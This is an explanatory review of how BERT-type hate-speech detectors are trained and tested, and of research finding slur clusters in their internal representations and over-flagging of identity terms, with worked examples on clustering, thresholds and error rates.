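# Slur clusters inside hate-speech detectors, and the false flagging of identity terms

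## How hate-speech detectors are trained and tested

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues trained a language model to detect hate speech and found a cluster of racial slurs among its internal representations of words (*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, 2022). Some people take this as a sign that the model judges texts by single words, others as a sign that it has learned how people mostly use those words.

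A hate-speech detector is a model that labels or scores a text for hate, toxicity or abuse. Social media companies use detectors to find posts for removal or human review, publishers run them on comment sections, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse appears on a platform.

Hate speech and toxicity are different, though the field often confuses them. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Its protected groups follow discrimination law, which covers characteristics such as race, religion, sex, disability and sexual orientation. Toxicity is a broader category. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run a free toxicity-scoring service called Perspective API since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service's definition of toxicity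 covers any rude or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion. Calling a referee blind and stupid may be toxic, but it isn't hate speech. The detector in which Durrani and colleagues found the slurs sorts texts into toxic and non-toxic, so strictly speaking it is a toxicity detector trained on hate-speech data.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Many detectors in the research literature build on BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced.

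Software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words usually stay whole, while rare or misspelled words break into several tokens. The software also adds a special marker at the front that doesn't represent any word. It then converts each token into a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token's identity and its position in the text.

These lists pass through 12 layers. (Durrani and colleagues also count the input as a layer, which makes 13.) In every layer, the model recomputes each token's list by mixing in information from the other tokens on both sides. At the input, the list for "live" depends only on the word and its position. A few layers up, "live" in "I live with two Muslims" and "live" in "live music tonight" have different lists because their neighbours differ. A word's list in a given context and layer is called its *representation*. A word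 that occurs 500 times in a collection of posts has 500 representations in each layer. Researchers can treat these as points in a space with 768 dimensions and look for points that lie close together.

The marker at the front goes through the same layers. After the last one, its 768 numbers serve as a summary of the whole text. Call this summary $C$. One further layer, a grid of weights $W$ with a row for each label, turns $C$ into a raw score per label, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

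$$p = \text{softmax}(CW^{\top}), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_k$ is the raw score for label $k$. Raw scores of 2 for "toxic" and 0 for "non-toxic" give a toxicity score of 0.88. The final representations of the words themselves never enter this last step. Whatever a slur contributes to the verdict has to reach the summary first.

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which the detector flags a text. Röttger and colleagues counted a text as hateful when Perspective's "identity attack" score reached 0.5, while Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, set the cutoff for the same score at 0.7. A post that scored 0.6 would therefore count as hateful only in the first study. Hartmann and colleagues explain that researchers often chose their thresholds study by study without reporting why. They add that Jigsaw normalised the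 scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a mix that no real platform has, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of such posts are toxic.

### Fine-tuning

BERT is first trained as a general model of English, without hate-speech labels. In this stage, called *pre-training*, Devlin and colleagues ran it over about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, hid 15% of the tokens, and trained it to predict the hidden ones from the words around them. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the original text.

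*Fine-tuning* is further training on labelled examples of one task. For a hate-speech detector, engineers add the small final layer $W$, feed in posts that people have labelled, and compute a loss for each post, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. For the post above, with its score of 0.88, the loss is 0.13 if the label is "toxic" and 2.13 if it is "non-toxic". The training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset a few times.

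Fine-tuning changes all the parameters, including the 110 million in standard BERT as well as the roughly 2,300 weights in the new layer for a three-label task. The labels can therefore reshape how the middle of the network represents words, which is why researchers might look for traces of the task there. Each label applies to the whole post, and the model gets no information about why annotators found a post hateful. Any feature that helps predict the label on the training posts will lower the loss, whether or not the annotators had it in mind.

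### Slurs and identity terms

A slur is a word conventionally used to demean members of a group. An identity term is a non-derogatory word for a group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black". Both appear in hateful posts and in harmless ones. Of these four examples, the third is invented and the others follow test sentences by Röttger and colleagues.

| Text | What it contains | Hateful? |
|---|---|---|
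| "You are just a [slur] to me." | a slur, as an attack | yes |
| "I'm the freshest [in-group form of the n-word] in the room." | a slur, reclaimed | no |
| "He called me a [slur] on the bus this morning." | a slur, quoted | no |
| "I live with two Muslims." | an identity term, neutral | no |

In *reclaimed use*, members of the targeted group use the slur among themselves for solidarity, pride or play. Recognizing this depends on knowing who is speaking, and a detector that receives only the text has no direct information about that. The quoted slur is easier to recognize in principle, because the sentence includes the words "he called me". The fourth example contains no slur, so flagging it is a different mistake from flagging the second or third, and the two mistakes may well have different causes.

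The line between slurs and identity terms shifts. HateCheck lists "q\*eer" as a reclaimed slur, though many people now use it as the ordinary word for their identity. Hate speech also doesn't have to contain slurs, and only one of the 18 kinds of hateful test in HateCheck is about them.

### Counting errors

Suppose a detector processes 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. The counts are made up.

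| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that the detector flags (45 of 900, or 5%). False positives are also called over-flagging. The *false negative rate* is the share of hateful posts that the detector misses (20 of 100, or 20%). *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are hateful (80 of 125, or 64%). Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

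Precision depends heavily on how common hate is. With both error rates unchanged, precision rises to 94% if half of all posts are hateful and drops to 14% if one in a hundred is. At 14%, about six of every seven flagged posts are not hateful. Precision measured on a dataset full of hate is therefore a poor guide to precision on a platform where hate is rare.

The overall false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of posts. Suppose 30 of the 900 harmless posts mention gay people, and the detector flags 15 of them. Its false positive rate is then 50% on those posts and about 3% on the other harmless posts, though the overall rate is still 5%.

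### HateXplain

Durrani and colleagues studied detectors trained on HateXplain, a dataset that Mathew, Saha and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name. Using a list of hate-related words, Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network with little moderation. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the post received the majority label. Mathew and colleagues set aside the 919 posts on which all three workers disagreed, leaving 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts.

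Mathew and colleagues include the middle label, "offensive", because people use some offensive words every day without hatred, including a reclaimed form of the n-word, and a usable detector has to cope with this. When they test for bias, however, they merge "hateful" and "offensive" into a single class, "toxic", which covers nearly 60% of the labelled posts. Gab supplies 88% of the hateful posts and Twitter 74% of the normal ones, so any feature typical of Gab posts will help a model guess the label.

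Annotators also named the groups that each post targeted, and for hateful and offensive posts they highlighted the words that justified their label. These highlights, called *rationales*, cover between five and six tokens on average, while the average post in the dataset has about 23.

Agreement between the HateXplain annotators was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Mathew and colleagues describe this as much higher than in other hate-speech datasets. Their fine-tuned BERT classified 69% of the test posts correctly, and some of its errors may be due to wrong labels. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a newer model disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two specialists reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic, including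 "normal" labels on posts that contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only posts where the model and the label differed, so this is not an estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset. But if they were right, at least 17% of the test posts have a questionable label, and detectors were correct to flag some of the HateXplain posts that seem to be over-flagged.

### HateCheck

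HateCheck avoids this problem because Röttger and colleagues wrote the test sentences themselves. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 NGOs that deal with online hate, and chose 29 functions that a detector should have. Each function has its own set of short texts. Eighteen functions concern hateful content, such as threats, slurs and disguised spellings. The other 11 concern harmless content that resembles it: reclaimed slurs, quoted hate, negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die"), and neutral and positive statements about a group. The 3,728 cases, 2,563 of them hateful, cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

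Five trained annotators checked each case, and Röttger and colleagues threw out those with unclear labels. Agreement was 0.93 on a comparable scale (Fleiss' kappa), which is high because they deliberately left out anything on which people reasonably differ, such as humour. A detector that fails HateCheck has therefore failed on easy cases. Röttger and colleagues stress that passing shows only that a detector lacks the particular weaknesses tested.

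Most cases come from templates with a slot for the group, which permits an *identity-controlled test*, a comparison in which only the group changes. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, count 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 hateful and 96 harmless. These exclude the 81 cases with reclaimed slurs, which use only five slurs that target Black people, gay people or women. Comparing the groups' false positive rates across the full suite therefore mixes the effect of the group with the effect of the slurs.

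HateCheck also tests detectors only on English texts, with no information about the speaker or the conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten more languages but drops the reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

### What platforms run now

Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day of service.

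Its likely successors work from a written policy. Some are *guard models*, language models fine-tuned for moderation. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, takes a text and a policy and outputs the probability that the text violates the policy. Its hate-speech policy explicitly mentions racial slurs, as Chance and Chang note, and permits positive references to protected groups. Others are general-purpose language models that receive instructions in a prompt. Wang and Song prompted four of these for a label, a confidence score and a written reason. On HateCheck, all four exceeded 95% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and on harmless cases).

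Meta began testing moderation tools built on large language models early in 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The company says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers when acting against violating content, but employees complain that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). A prompted general-purpose model may not have been fine-tuned on a dataset like HateXplain, so what researchers find inside a BERT-type detector may not apply to it.

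## Slur clusters inside fine-tuned detectors

Durrani and colleagues were studying how fine-tuning changes the way a model represents words, and were not looking for slurs. Their three test tasks were hate-speech detection, sentiment analysis (deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative), and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither). For each task, they fine-tuned BERT, XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual model), and ALBERT (a compact variant of BERT that uses the same parameters in every layer).

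Much earlier research on representations relied on *probing*, in which a researcher picks a property, such as part of speech, and trains a small classifier to predict it from the representations. Probing finds only the properties that someone thought to look for, and a good score may come from what the classifier itself learned. Durrani and colleagues instead used latent concept analysis, which *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) introduced for pre-trained BERT. Software first groups the representations without labels, and researchers then check what the members of each group have in common.

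### Grouping the words

Durrani and colleagues ran the HateXplain training posts through each model before fine-tuning (the "base" model) and after. Because the posts were the same, any difference between the two sets of groups comes from the model. They collected each word's representation at every layer. When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' representations, so a misspelled slur still counted as one word.

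They then clustered each layer separately. At the start, every instance of a word is a cluster of its own. The algorithm merges two clusters, then two more, and continues until a chosen number $K$ remains. *Ward's criterion* determines which two to merge: the pair that adds least to the total squared distance between the members and the centres of their clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the addition is

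$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

Merging two single words at a squared distance of 4 raises the total squared distance from words to their cluster centres by 2, while merging two ten-word clusters whose centres are equally far apart raises it by 20. The algorithm chooses the merger with the smallest increase, so it tends to combine small clusters before large ones. It never undoes a merger.

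Durrani and colleagues used $K = 600$ clusters for each layer. They had tried two standard techniques for choosing $K$, but one produced many clusters of fewer than five words and the other gave 10 as the best value. They found the same overall pattern across layers with 1,000 clusters.

The contents of a cluster can still depend on $K$. Dalvi and colleagues showed annotators 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters from base BERT, and the annotators judged that 142 of the pairs would also make sense as one larger cluster. A cluster of ethnic slurs at $K = 600$ might be part of a broader cluster of insults at $K = 200$.

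The algorithm also returns 600 clusters whether or not the words form 600 natural groups. Dalvi and colleagues therefore asked three annotators to examine 279 of the 1,000 clusters they had found in the last layer of base BERT, using news text. The annotators found a recognizable common property in 243 of them (87%). Some clusters were surprisingly specific. BERT separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money. Other clusters grouped words by the people they refer to. One contained words for female relatives together with "maid" and "housekeeper", and another, names from the Arab world. A model may therefore sort words by social group before anyone trains it on hate speech.

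Memory limits how many representations the method can cluster. Durrani and colleagues report that clustering 250,000 representations takes about 400 gigabytes, and the labelled posts in HateXplain contain roughly 450,000 tokens. Researchers usually leave out some words at this scale. Dalvi and colleagues cut about 5 million tokens to 210,000 by dropping function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. These choices affect how much weight a common slur has in the clustering.

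### Labelling a cluster as toxic

Up to this point the labels of the posts play no direct part, although in a fine-tuned model they have already shaped the representations. To connect the clusters with the labels, Durrani and colleagues adapted an alignment function from *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), where it matched clusters with human categories such as nouns or suffixes. For a cluster $C$ and a comparison set $S$, the function first computes the share of the cluster's members that also appear in the set:

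$$a(C,S)=\frac{|C\cap S|}{|C|}$$

Its value is 1 (aligned) if $a(C,S)$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, and 0 (not aligned) otherwise. Durrani and colleagues set $\theta$ at 0.95. The function works in one direction only, so a cluster of 20 words can align with a set of 100,000 without the set aligning with the cluster.

For hate speech, the comparison sets are words from posts labelled toxic and words from posts labelled non-toxic. A cluster counts as toxic if at least 95% of its members come from toxic posts, as non-toxic if at least 95% come from non-toxic posts, and as neutral otherwise. Durrani and colleagues call every cluster an *encoded concept*, and call a toxic or non-toxic cluster a *polarised concept*. They considered only clusters with more than five different words.

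A "word" here means one occurrence in one post. Suppose a cluster has 20 members: seven instances of one slur, five of another, and eight spread over four other slurs. Nineteen come from toxic posts, and the last comes from "He called me a [slur] on the bus this morning", which annotators labelled normal. The toxic share is exactly 95%, so the cluster counts as toxic. If two of the 20 came from harmless posts, the share would be 90% and the cluster would be neutral, as would a cluster of commas with 12 members from toxic posts and eight from harmless ones. A cluster can therefore be labelled neutral despite a strong association with toxic posts, if it narrowly misses the threshold.

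About 59% of the labelled HateXplain posts are toxic. If words fell into clusters at random, a cluster of 20 would reach the toxic threshold about one time in 2,300. A cluster of six, the smallest size allowed, would reach it only if all six members came from toxic posts, which would happen about one time in 23. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the large polarised concepts, but it could explain a few of the smallest.

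Wrong labels have the opposite effect. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports that some test posts are mistakenly labeled "normal". If the training posts contain similar mistakes, each one makes a slur cluster less likely to be classed as toxic. In the example above, one more such mistake would be enough to change the toxic cluster to neutral.

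### Cluster 227

Durrani and colleagues found cluster 227 in layer 10 of the BERT detector. Its listed members include the n-word, a slur for Pakistanis, a slur for Muslims and a class insult for rural white Americans. They describe it as a cluster of racial slurs, which doesn't quite fit the last word. People use all of these words to insult others for belonging to a group, but the groups differ, so the cluster is not organized around one ethnicity or religion. Durrani and colleagues also print word clouds of toxic clusters from layer 12 of BERT and layer 10 of XLM-RoBERTa.

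Before fine-tuning, all the clusters in all the models were neutral. After fine-tuning for hate speech or sentiment, polarised concepts appeared, mainly in the higher layers. ALBERT was the exception, with polarised concepts from layer 3 onwards. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to its layers sharing the same parameters, which means training cannot adapt the higher layers to the task without changing the lower ones too.

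The layers near the input changed least. In the sentiment models, 52% of the clusters at BERT's input matched a cluster of the base model, compared with 46% for XLM-RoBERTa and 38% for ALBERT. The strict 95% threshold for a match keeps these figures low, even for layers that supposedly keep their general knowledge of language. When Durrani and colleagues compared layers within the same base model, the overlap reached only about 40% in the lower layers and stayed below 10% in the higher ones. The overlap between base and fine-tuned models shrank towards the top and disappeared near the last layer.

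Durrani and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to tag each word with its part of speech. In the last layers of this model, about 84% of the clusters matched a single part of speech, compared with at most 23% in base BERT. In the sentiment model the share fell below 5%, presumably because a word's part of speech is little help in predicting whether a review is positive. Fine-tuning seems to reorganize the upper layers around the distinction used in the labels, which for a hate-speech detector is toxic versus non-toxic.

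For natural language inference, they found no polarised concepts. They suggest that single words are good clues to sentiment and toxicity, while inference depends on how two sentences relate. They also say their method may miss the relevant units because it looks only at individual words, not phrases.

Durrani and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely heavily on lexical triggers, based on the polarised concepts and on a test in which they added words from those concepts to other posts. The clusters alone don't establish this reliance.

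### Labels leaking into every word

In the upper layers, each word's representation includes information from the whole post. If that information includes whether the post is toxic, clusters of ordinary words will look polarised too.

If one of the 768 numbers were +10 for every word in a toxic post and −10 for every word in a harmless post, and the others varied much less, words from the same kind of post would be close together. Words from opposite kinds would be at least 400 apart in squared distance. The algorithm would therefore merge words from the same kind of post long before it merged any from opposite kinds. Every cluster would pass the 95% rule, whether it contained slurs or commas, because its words would all come from the same kind of post.

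Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) measured how far this happens in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*. They fine-tuned three BERT-type models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa) on Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw had collected and people had labelled as toxic or not. They then grouped words from 9,000 of the comments into 600 clusters per layer. They called a cluster "class-based" if over 90% of its members came from comments with the same label, and "mixed" otherwise.

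| Layer | BERT: toxic | BERT: non-toxic | BERT: mixed | RoBERTa: mixed | XLM-RoBERTa: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 30 | 15 | 555 | 563 | 565 |
| 6 | 48 | 15 | 537 | 521 | 553 |
| 8 | 49 | 23 | 528 | 82 | 259 |
| 10 | 73 | 116 | 411 | 38 | 118 |
| 11 | 110 | 298 | 192 | 21 | 38 |
| 12 | 155 | 374 | 71 | 6 | 22 |

At layer 0 no information has passed between words, so a word's representation cannot reflect the label of the comment it appears in. BERT's 30 toxic clusters at this layer must come from the words themselves (or from chance, for very small clusters). The number of toxic clusters grows slowly, to 49 at layer 8. Class-based clusters multiply in the last layers, and most of the new ones are non-toxic.

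The model has probably split ordinary words according to the comment they came from, since English is unlikely to have 374 groups of words that people use almost exclusively in harmless comments. In the last layer, 88% of BERT's clusters, 96% of XLM-RoBERTa's and 99% of RoBERTa's are class-based. When 594 of 600 clusters carry a label, finding a slur cluster among them adds almost no information.

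These counts don't apply exactly to the HateXplain detectors. Yu and colleagues used different data and a looser threshold, and they also treated the marker at the front of each text as a word and kept every instance of it. The model classifies each text using the summary held at this marker, so clusters made of markers are bound to be class-based in the last layer. These clusters may account for a good part of the increase.

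The counts can be used to judge roughly how much weight to give each example. Cluster 227 is from layer 10 of BERT, where about two thirds of the clusters in Yu and colleagues' model were still mixed, so a cluster there would not necessarily be labeled toxic. The example from layer 10 of XLM-RoBERTa is weaker because 80% of that model's clusters were already class-based at that layer. The example from the last layer of BERT is weaker still.

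Another result from the same study shows why clusters need a minimum size. Yu and colleagues also prompted Llama 2, a general-purpose model, to classify the comments without fine-tuning it, and clustered only the last token of each prompt. At the input layer, this token is the same for every comment, so it carries no information about them. Yet 192 of the 193 clusters at this layer counted as class-based. Nearly all the comments probably fell into one large mixed cluster, which would leave one comment in each of the others, and a cluster with only one comment always counts as class-based. Durrani and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each cluster to contain more than five different words.

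According to the layer-by-layer counts, only 90 of the 199 clusters (45%) in the last layer of Llama 2 were class-based, but the text of the paper gives 83%. If the counts are right, the prompted model's representations separated the labels much less cleanly than the fine-tuned detectors' did.

### Do the clusters ignore context?

The 95% rule can pick out a detector that uses context, so a slur cluster is not necessarily the list of forbidden words that people often picture.

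A slur might occur 80 times in toxic training posts and 20 times in harmless ones. A detector that ignored context would represent all 100 instances in much the same way, so they would form one cluster with a toxic share of 80%, which counts as neutral. A detector that distinguished hostile from harmless uses might put the 80 hostile instances in one cluster, which would be 100% toxic, and the other 20 elsewhere. For a slur with this mix of uses, a polarised concept is therefore evidence that the model treats some instances differently from others.

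A slur that occurs almost only in toxic posts will form a cluster that passes the rule whether or not the model uses context, for example if 98 of the slur's 100 instances are toxic.

Comparing with the base models helps a little here. The rule uses the posts' labels, not the model's predictions, so it also applies to base models. If base BERT had grouped slurs that appear almost only in toxic posts into a separate cluster, that cluster would have counted as toxic, but Durrani and colleagues found no such cluster. Either base BERT mixed these slurs with other words, or its slur clusters included too many instances from harmless posts to count as toxic. Fine-tuning could have produced cluster 227 by pulling slurs out of mixed clusters, by separating hostile uses from harmless ones, or both.

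To find out which, someone would have to check which cluster contains the harmless instances of the same slurs. If they are also in cluster 227, the list-of-words picture is roughly right. If they are in a different cluster, the model has separated the uses, at least on these posts. The word clouds are not enough to tell, because they show how often each word appears in the cluster, not where its other instances are.

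Researchers would have to check even a clean separation on new posts, because Durrani and colleagues clustered the same posts they had used to train the models. A model can learn the labels of particular training posts without learning a general rule about quotation or reclaimed use.

### Polarised concepts as a sign of reliance on single words

In the last layer of Yu and colleagues' natural language inference models, 82% of RoBERTa's clusters and 58% of XLM-RoBERTa's were class-based, although the task depends on how two sentences relate. This casts doubt on Durrani and colleagues' explanation for natural language inference, which implies that polarised concepts appear when single words are strong clues. Durrani and colleagues found no polarised concepts in XLM-RoBERTa, and the results may differ partly because Yu and colleagues included the front marker.

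BERT had no class-based clusters in the last layer, but it still scored 84%, far above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that it may not have captured the task. Given that score, though, the information it needed must have been present in a form that the clustering missed. So polarised concepts can appear in a task where single words don't determine the label, and a model can perform well without such concepts.

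A detector with far more toxic than non-toxic clusters does not necessarily lean towards calling posts toxic. Durrani and colleagues tested for this kind of bias in sentiment models. Negative clusters dominated the last two layers of their BERT model, while positive clusters were more common in ALBERT. Yet both models, along with XLM-RoBERTa, labelled most of a set of 37,000 random sentences negative. The share was 69.5% for BERT, 67.4% for XLM-RoBERTa and 64.4% for ALBERT.

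The order weakly supports the idea, but ALBERT labelled nearly two thirds of the sentences negative despite having more positive clusters than negative ones. With only three models, a difference of five points could easily be a coincidence. Durrani and colleagues found no clear evidence of a link and leave the question open.

Yu and colleagues' cluster counts give another reason for doubt. In layer 11 of their XLM-RoBERTa sentiment model, 256 clusters were negative and 110 positive. In layer 12, 105 were negative and 270 positive. Both layers belong to the same model, with the same predictions, so at least one of these ratios must be a poor guide to the model's bias toward either label. In the last layer of their toxicity models, non-toxic clusters outnumber toxic ones by more than two to one in BERT and more than five to one in RoBERTa, but this doesn't mean the detectors rarely flag harmless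 comments.

### What Durrani and colleagues did not count

Durrani and colleagues give examples of slur clusters but don't count them. Their charts count toxic, non-toxic and neutral clusters in each layer, but a toxic cluster may contain no slurs, only swear words, names of targeted groups, or ordinary words that happen to come from toxic posts. The charts therefore don't show whether Cluster 227 is one of two slur clusters in its layer or one of thirty.

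They also did not measure false positives. To connect a slur cluster to over-flagging, a researcher would need to show that words in harmless posts that the detector flags fall into the cluster more often than words in harmless posts that it passes.

Yu and colleagues describe one false positive, a harmless comment that contained religious and cultural terms and expressed positive feelings. Their RoBERTa detector labelled it toxic, and their method matched it to a cluster that included vulgar insults and a racial slur. They suggest that the model had learned to associate religion and culture with toxicity.

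The suggestion is reasonable, but the match is weak evidence for it. Yu and colleagues base their explanations mainly on the last layer. In that layer of the RoBERTa detector, the most influential word or marker belonged to a cluster with the same label as the verdict 99.7% of the time. Once the detector had called the comment toxic, the most influential word or marker was almost certain to belong to a toxic cluster, and toxic clusters often contain insults. The result would look much the same if something else in the comment had caused the mistake.

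### Later research

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the analysis on HateXplain detectors or counted their slur clusters. Researchers have used latent concept analysis for other purposes. For example, *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) compares the clusters in code models before and after fine-tuning.

The closest follow-up, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), compared the hierarchical method with two that need less computation, on several tasks including the Jigsaw comments. One was K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres. The other learns a "codebook" of 400 reference vectors and assigns each word to the nearest one. Three language models then ranked how well the resulting clusters explained a classifier's predictions. For BERT on the Jigsaw comments, the codebook and the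 hierarchical method had nearly equal average ranks of 1.72 and 1.75 (lower is better), and K-means did worse, at 2.48.

In one of their examples, a model misclassified a harmless comment as toxic. K-means matched the comment to a cluster that included strongly toxic words, the hierarchical method matched it to a broad collection of comments about conflicts, and the codebook matched it to argumentative exchanges. The explanation of a false alarm can therefore depend on the clustering method, since a reader might blame toxic vocabulary after seeing only the K-means result but a quarrelsome tone after seeing only the codebook.

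Yu, Garg and colleagues worked only with the last layer, where leaking labels are the biggest problem, but their codebook method would make a full replication much easier. It processed 500,000 tokens in about nine minutes with 2.5 gigabytes of memory, whereas the hierarchical method needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens. A researcher could now cluster all the words in HateXplain at every layer.

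Other studies have looked for groups of slurs in models not fine-tuned as detectors. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, divided tokens from toxic comments into 32 clusters in each of two general-purpose models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. Most of the largest clusters contained function words and other frequent words. Profanity, slurs and garbled strings were concentrated in the clusters farthest from their counterparts in non-toxic comments. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation down into a small number of active features. The researchers fed a string of profane and derogatory words into two language models and, after a manual check, kept three to eight relevant features per layer for each of their two search methods. Because they searched with profane words, their result shows that such features exist but not how prominent they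 are.

If general-purpose models already group slurs together, fine-tuning may not have to create the grouping from scratch. But Makarov's clusters come only from toxic comments, so they cannot show whether the models separate hostile uses of slurs from harmless ones.

Older evidence suggests that training on hate speech can tighten the grouping. *Predictive Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection on Twitter* (2018) describes a simpler model, in which a word starts from the same vector in every sentence. The researchers clustered the most influential words before and after training. A standard measure of cluster separation was 35% higher afterwards, and they concluded that training had pushed hate-related words together. Because they clustered one vector per word, a post's label could not leak into the vectors for individual uses of a word, as it can in the upper layers of BERT. But they looked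 only at influential words and sorted them into just five clusters.

Training doesn't always have this effect on slurs. *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection* (2023) compares representations in layer 8 of multilingual BERT before and after fine-tuning on posts from Kenya and India. Slurs moved more than names of targeted groups, random words or function words in the Kenyan model, but less than random words in the Indian model. The researchers suspect that the Indian model, which also performed poorly, had not learned to associate slurs with extreme speech.

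## Why training produces slur clusters

Durrani and colleagues found no toxic clusters in base BERT, so fine-tuning must have produced cluster 227. Pre-trained models do, however, already represent slurs differently from neutral words for the same groups. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to associate slurs with the toxic label, partly because of how researchers collect the training posts and partly because of how annotators read them.

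### A direction for slurs

Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alacam (2023), in *Identifying Slurs and Lexical Hate Speech via Light-Weight Dimension Projection*, expected a slur's representation to differ in a systematic way from that of its neutral counterpart. To find the difference, they borrowed an existing technique for discovering dimensions of meaning. In its simplest form, the technique takes $n$ pairs of words, subtracts the neutral word's representation $t_i$ from the slur's representation $s_i$, and averages the results:

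$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-t_i)$$

The subtraction removes most of what the two words share, such as the group they refer to, and averaging cancels out differences specific to individual pairs. The remainder, $d$, is a direction that runs from neutral to derogatory. For a new word with representation $v$, $v\cdot d/\lVert d\rVert$ measures how far the word lies along that direction, and a high value suggests a slur.

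Suppose each word's representation had only two numbers, the first for the group it refers to and the second for how derogatory it is. The neutral word for group A is at (0, 0) and the slur at (0, 2). For group B, the neutral word is at (6, 0) and the slur at (6, 2). The slur differs from the neutral word by (0, 2) in both groups, so the second number alone separates slurs from neutral words. Yet the slurs would not form a cluster, because each is 2 away from its own group's neutral word and 6 away from the other slur. A clustering algorithm would therefore sort the four words by group.

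If fine-tuning stretched the second number fivefold, each slur would be 10 away from its neutral counterpart and still 6 from the other slur, so the algorithm would group the slurs together. This would explain how base BERT can have a slur direction but no toxic clusters, and why cluster 227 mixes slurs for different groups. This explanation is a conjecture, because Durrani and colleagues did not measure how fine-tuning changed any such direction.

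Hoeken and colleagues report that their method predicts slurs effectively, which they take as support for a linguistic theory that the meaning of slurs is stable across contexts. If they are right, a quoted slur will score much like a hostile one along this direction. The model may still hold the context in the information that the projection discards when it reduces 768 numbers to one. A year later, in *Hateful Word in Context Classification*, Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam (2024) pointed out that people often express hate through non-standard or new uses of words, which models trained on general language may overlook.

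### Group names near swear words

Neutral words for groups can also pick up an association with abuse during pre-training. Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues (*SOS*, 2022) measured this association in 15 sets of word embeddings, an older kind of representation with one fixed vector per word. They averaged the vectors of 279 swear words and computed the cosine similarity between this average and the vector of each identity term. They then rescaled the scores within each set, from 0 for the lowest-scoring identity term to 1 for the highest.

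In 14 of the 15 sets, words for women, LGBTQ people and non-white ethnic groups scored higher on average than words for men, straight people and white ethnic groups. In vectors trained on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, words for women averaged 0.88 and words for men 0.70. Training on cleaner text didn't remove the association. The highest score for LGBTQ terms, 0.67, came from vectors trained on Wikipedia and a news archive. Because the scores were rescaled, they only compare identity terms with one another, so a score of 0.67 is weak evidence of how close a term is to profanity in absolute terms.

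The pattern is much weaker in BERT-type models. *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (Elsafoury, 2023) tested for it with 1,638 pairs of sentences, made from 78 identity terms and 21 pairs of words. One sentence in each pair described a member of the group with a profane or unpleasant word and the other with a nice one, as in "You are a dumb Asian" and "You are a friendly Asian". Elsafoury counted how often the model gave the rest of the sentence a higher probability after the unpleasant word than after the nice one.

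BERT did so for 58% of the pairs about non-white groups and 50% of those about white groups. For sexual orientation, the rates were 58% for LGBTQ terms and 71% for "heterosexual" and "cisgender". None of the differences between marginalised and other groups was statistically significant. The templates' odd English ("You are a awful Asian") may have affected the probabilities.

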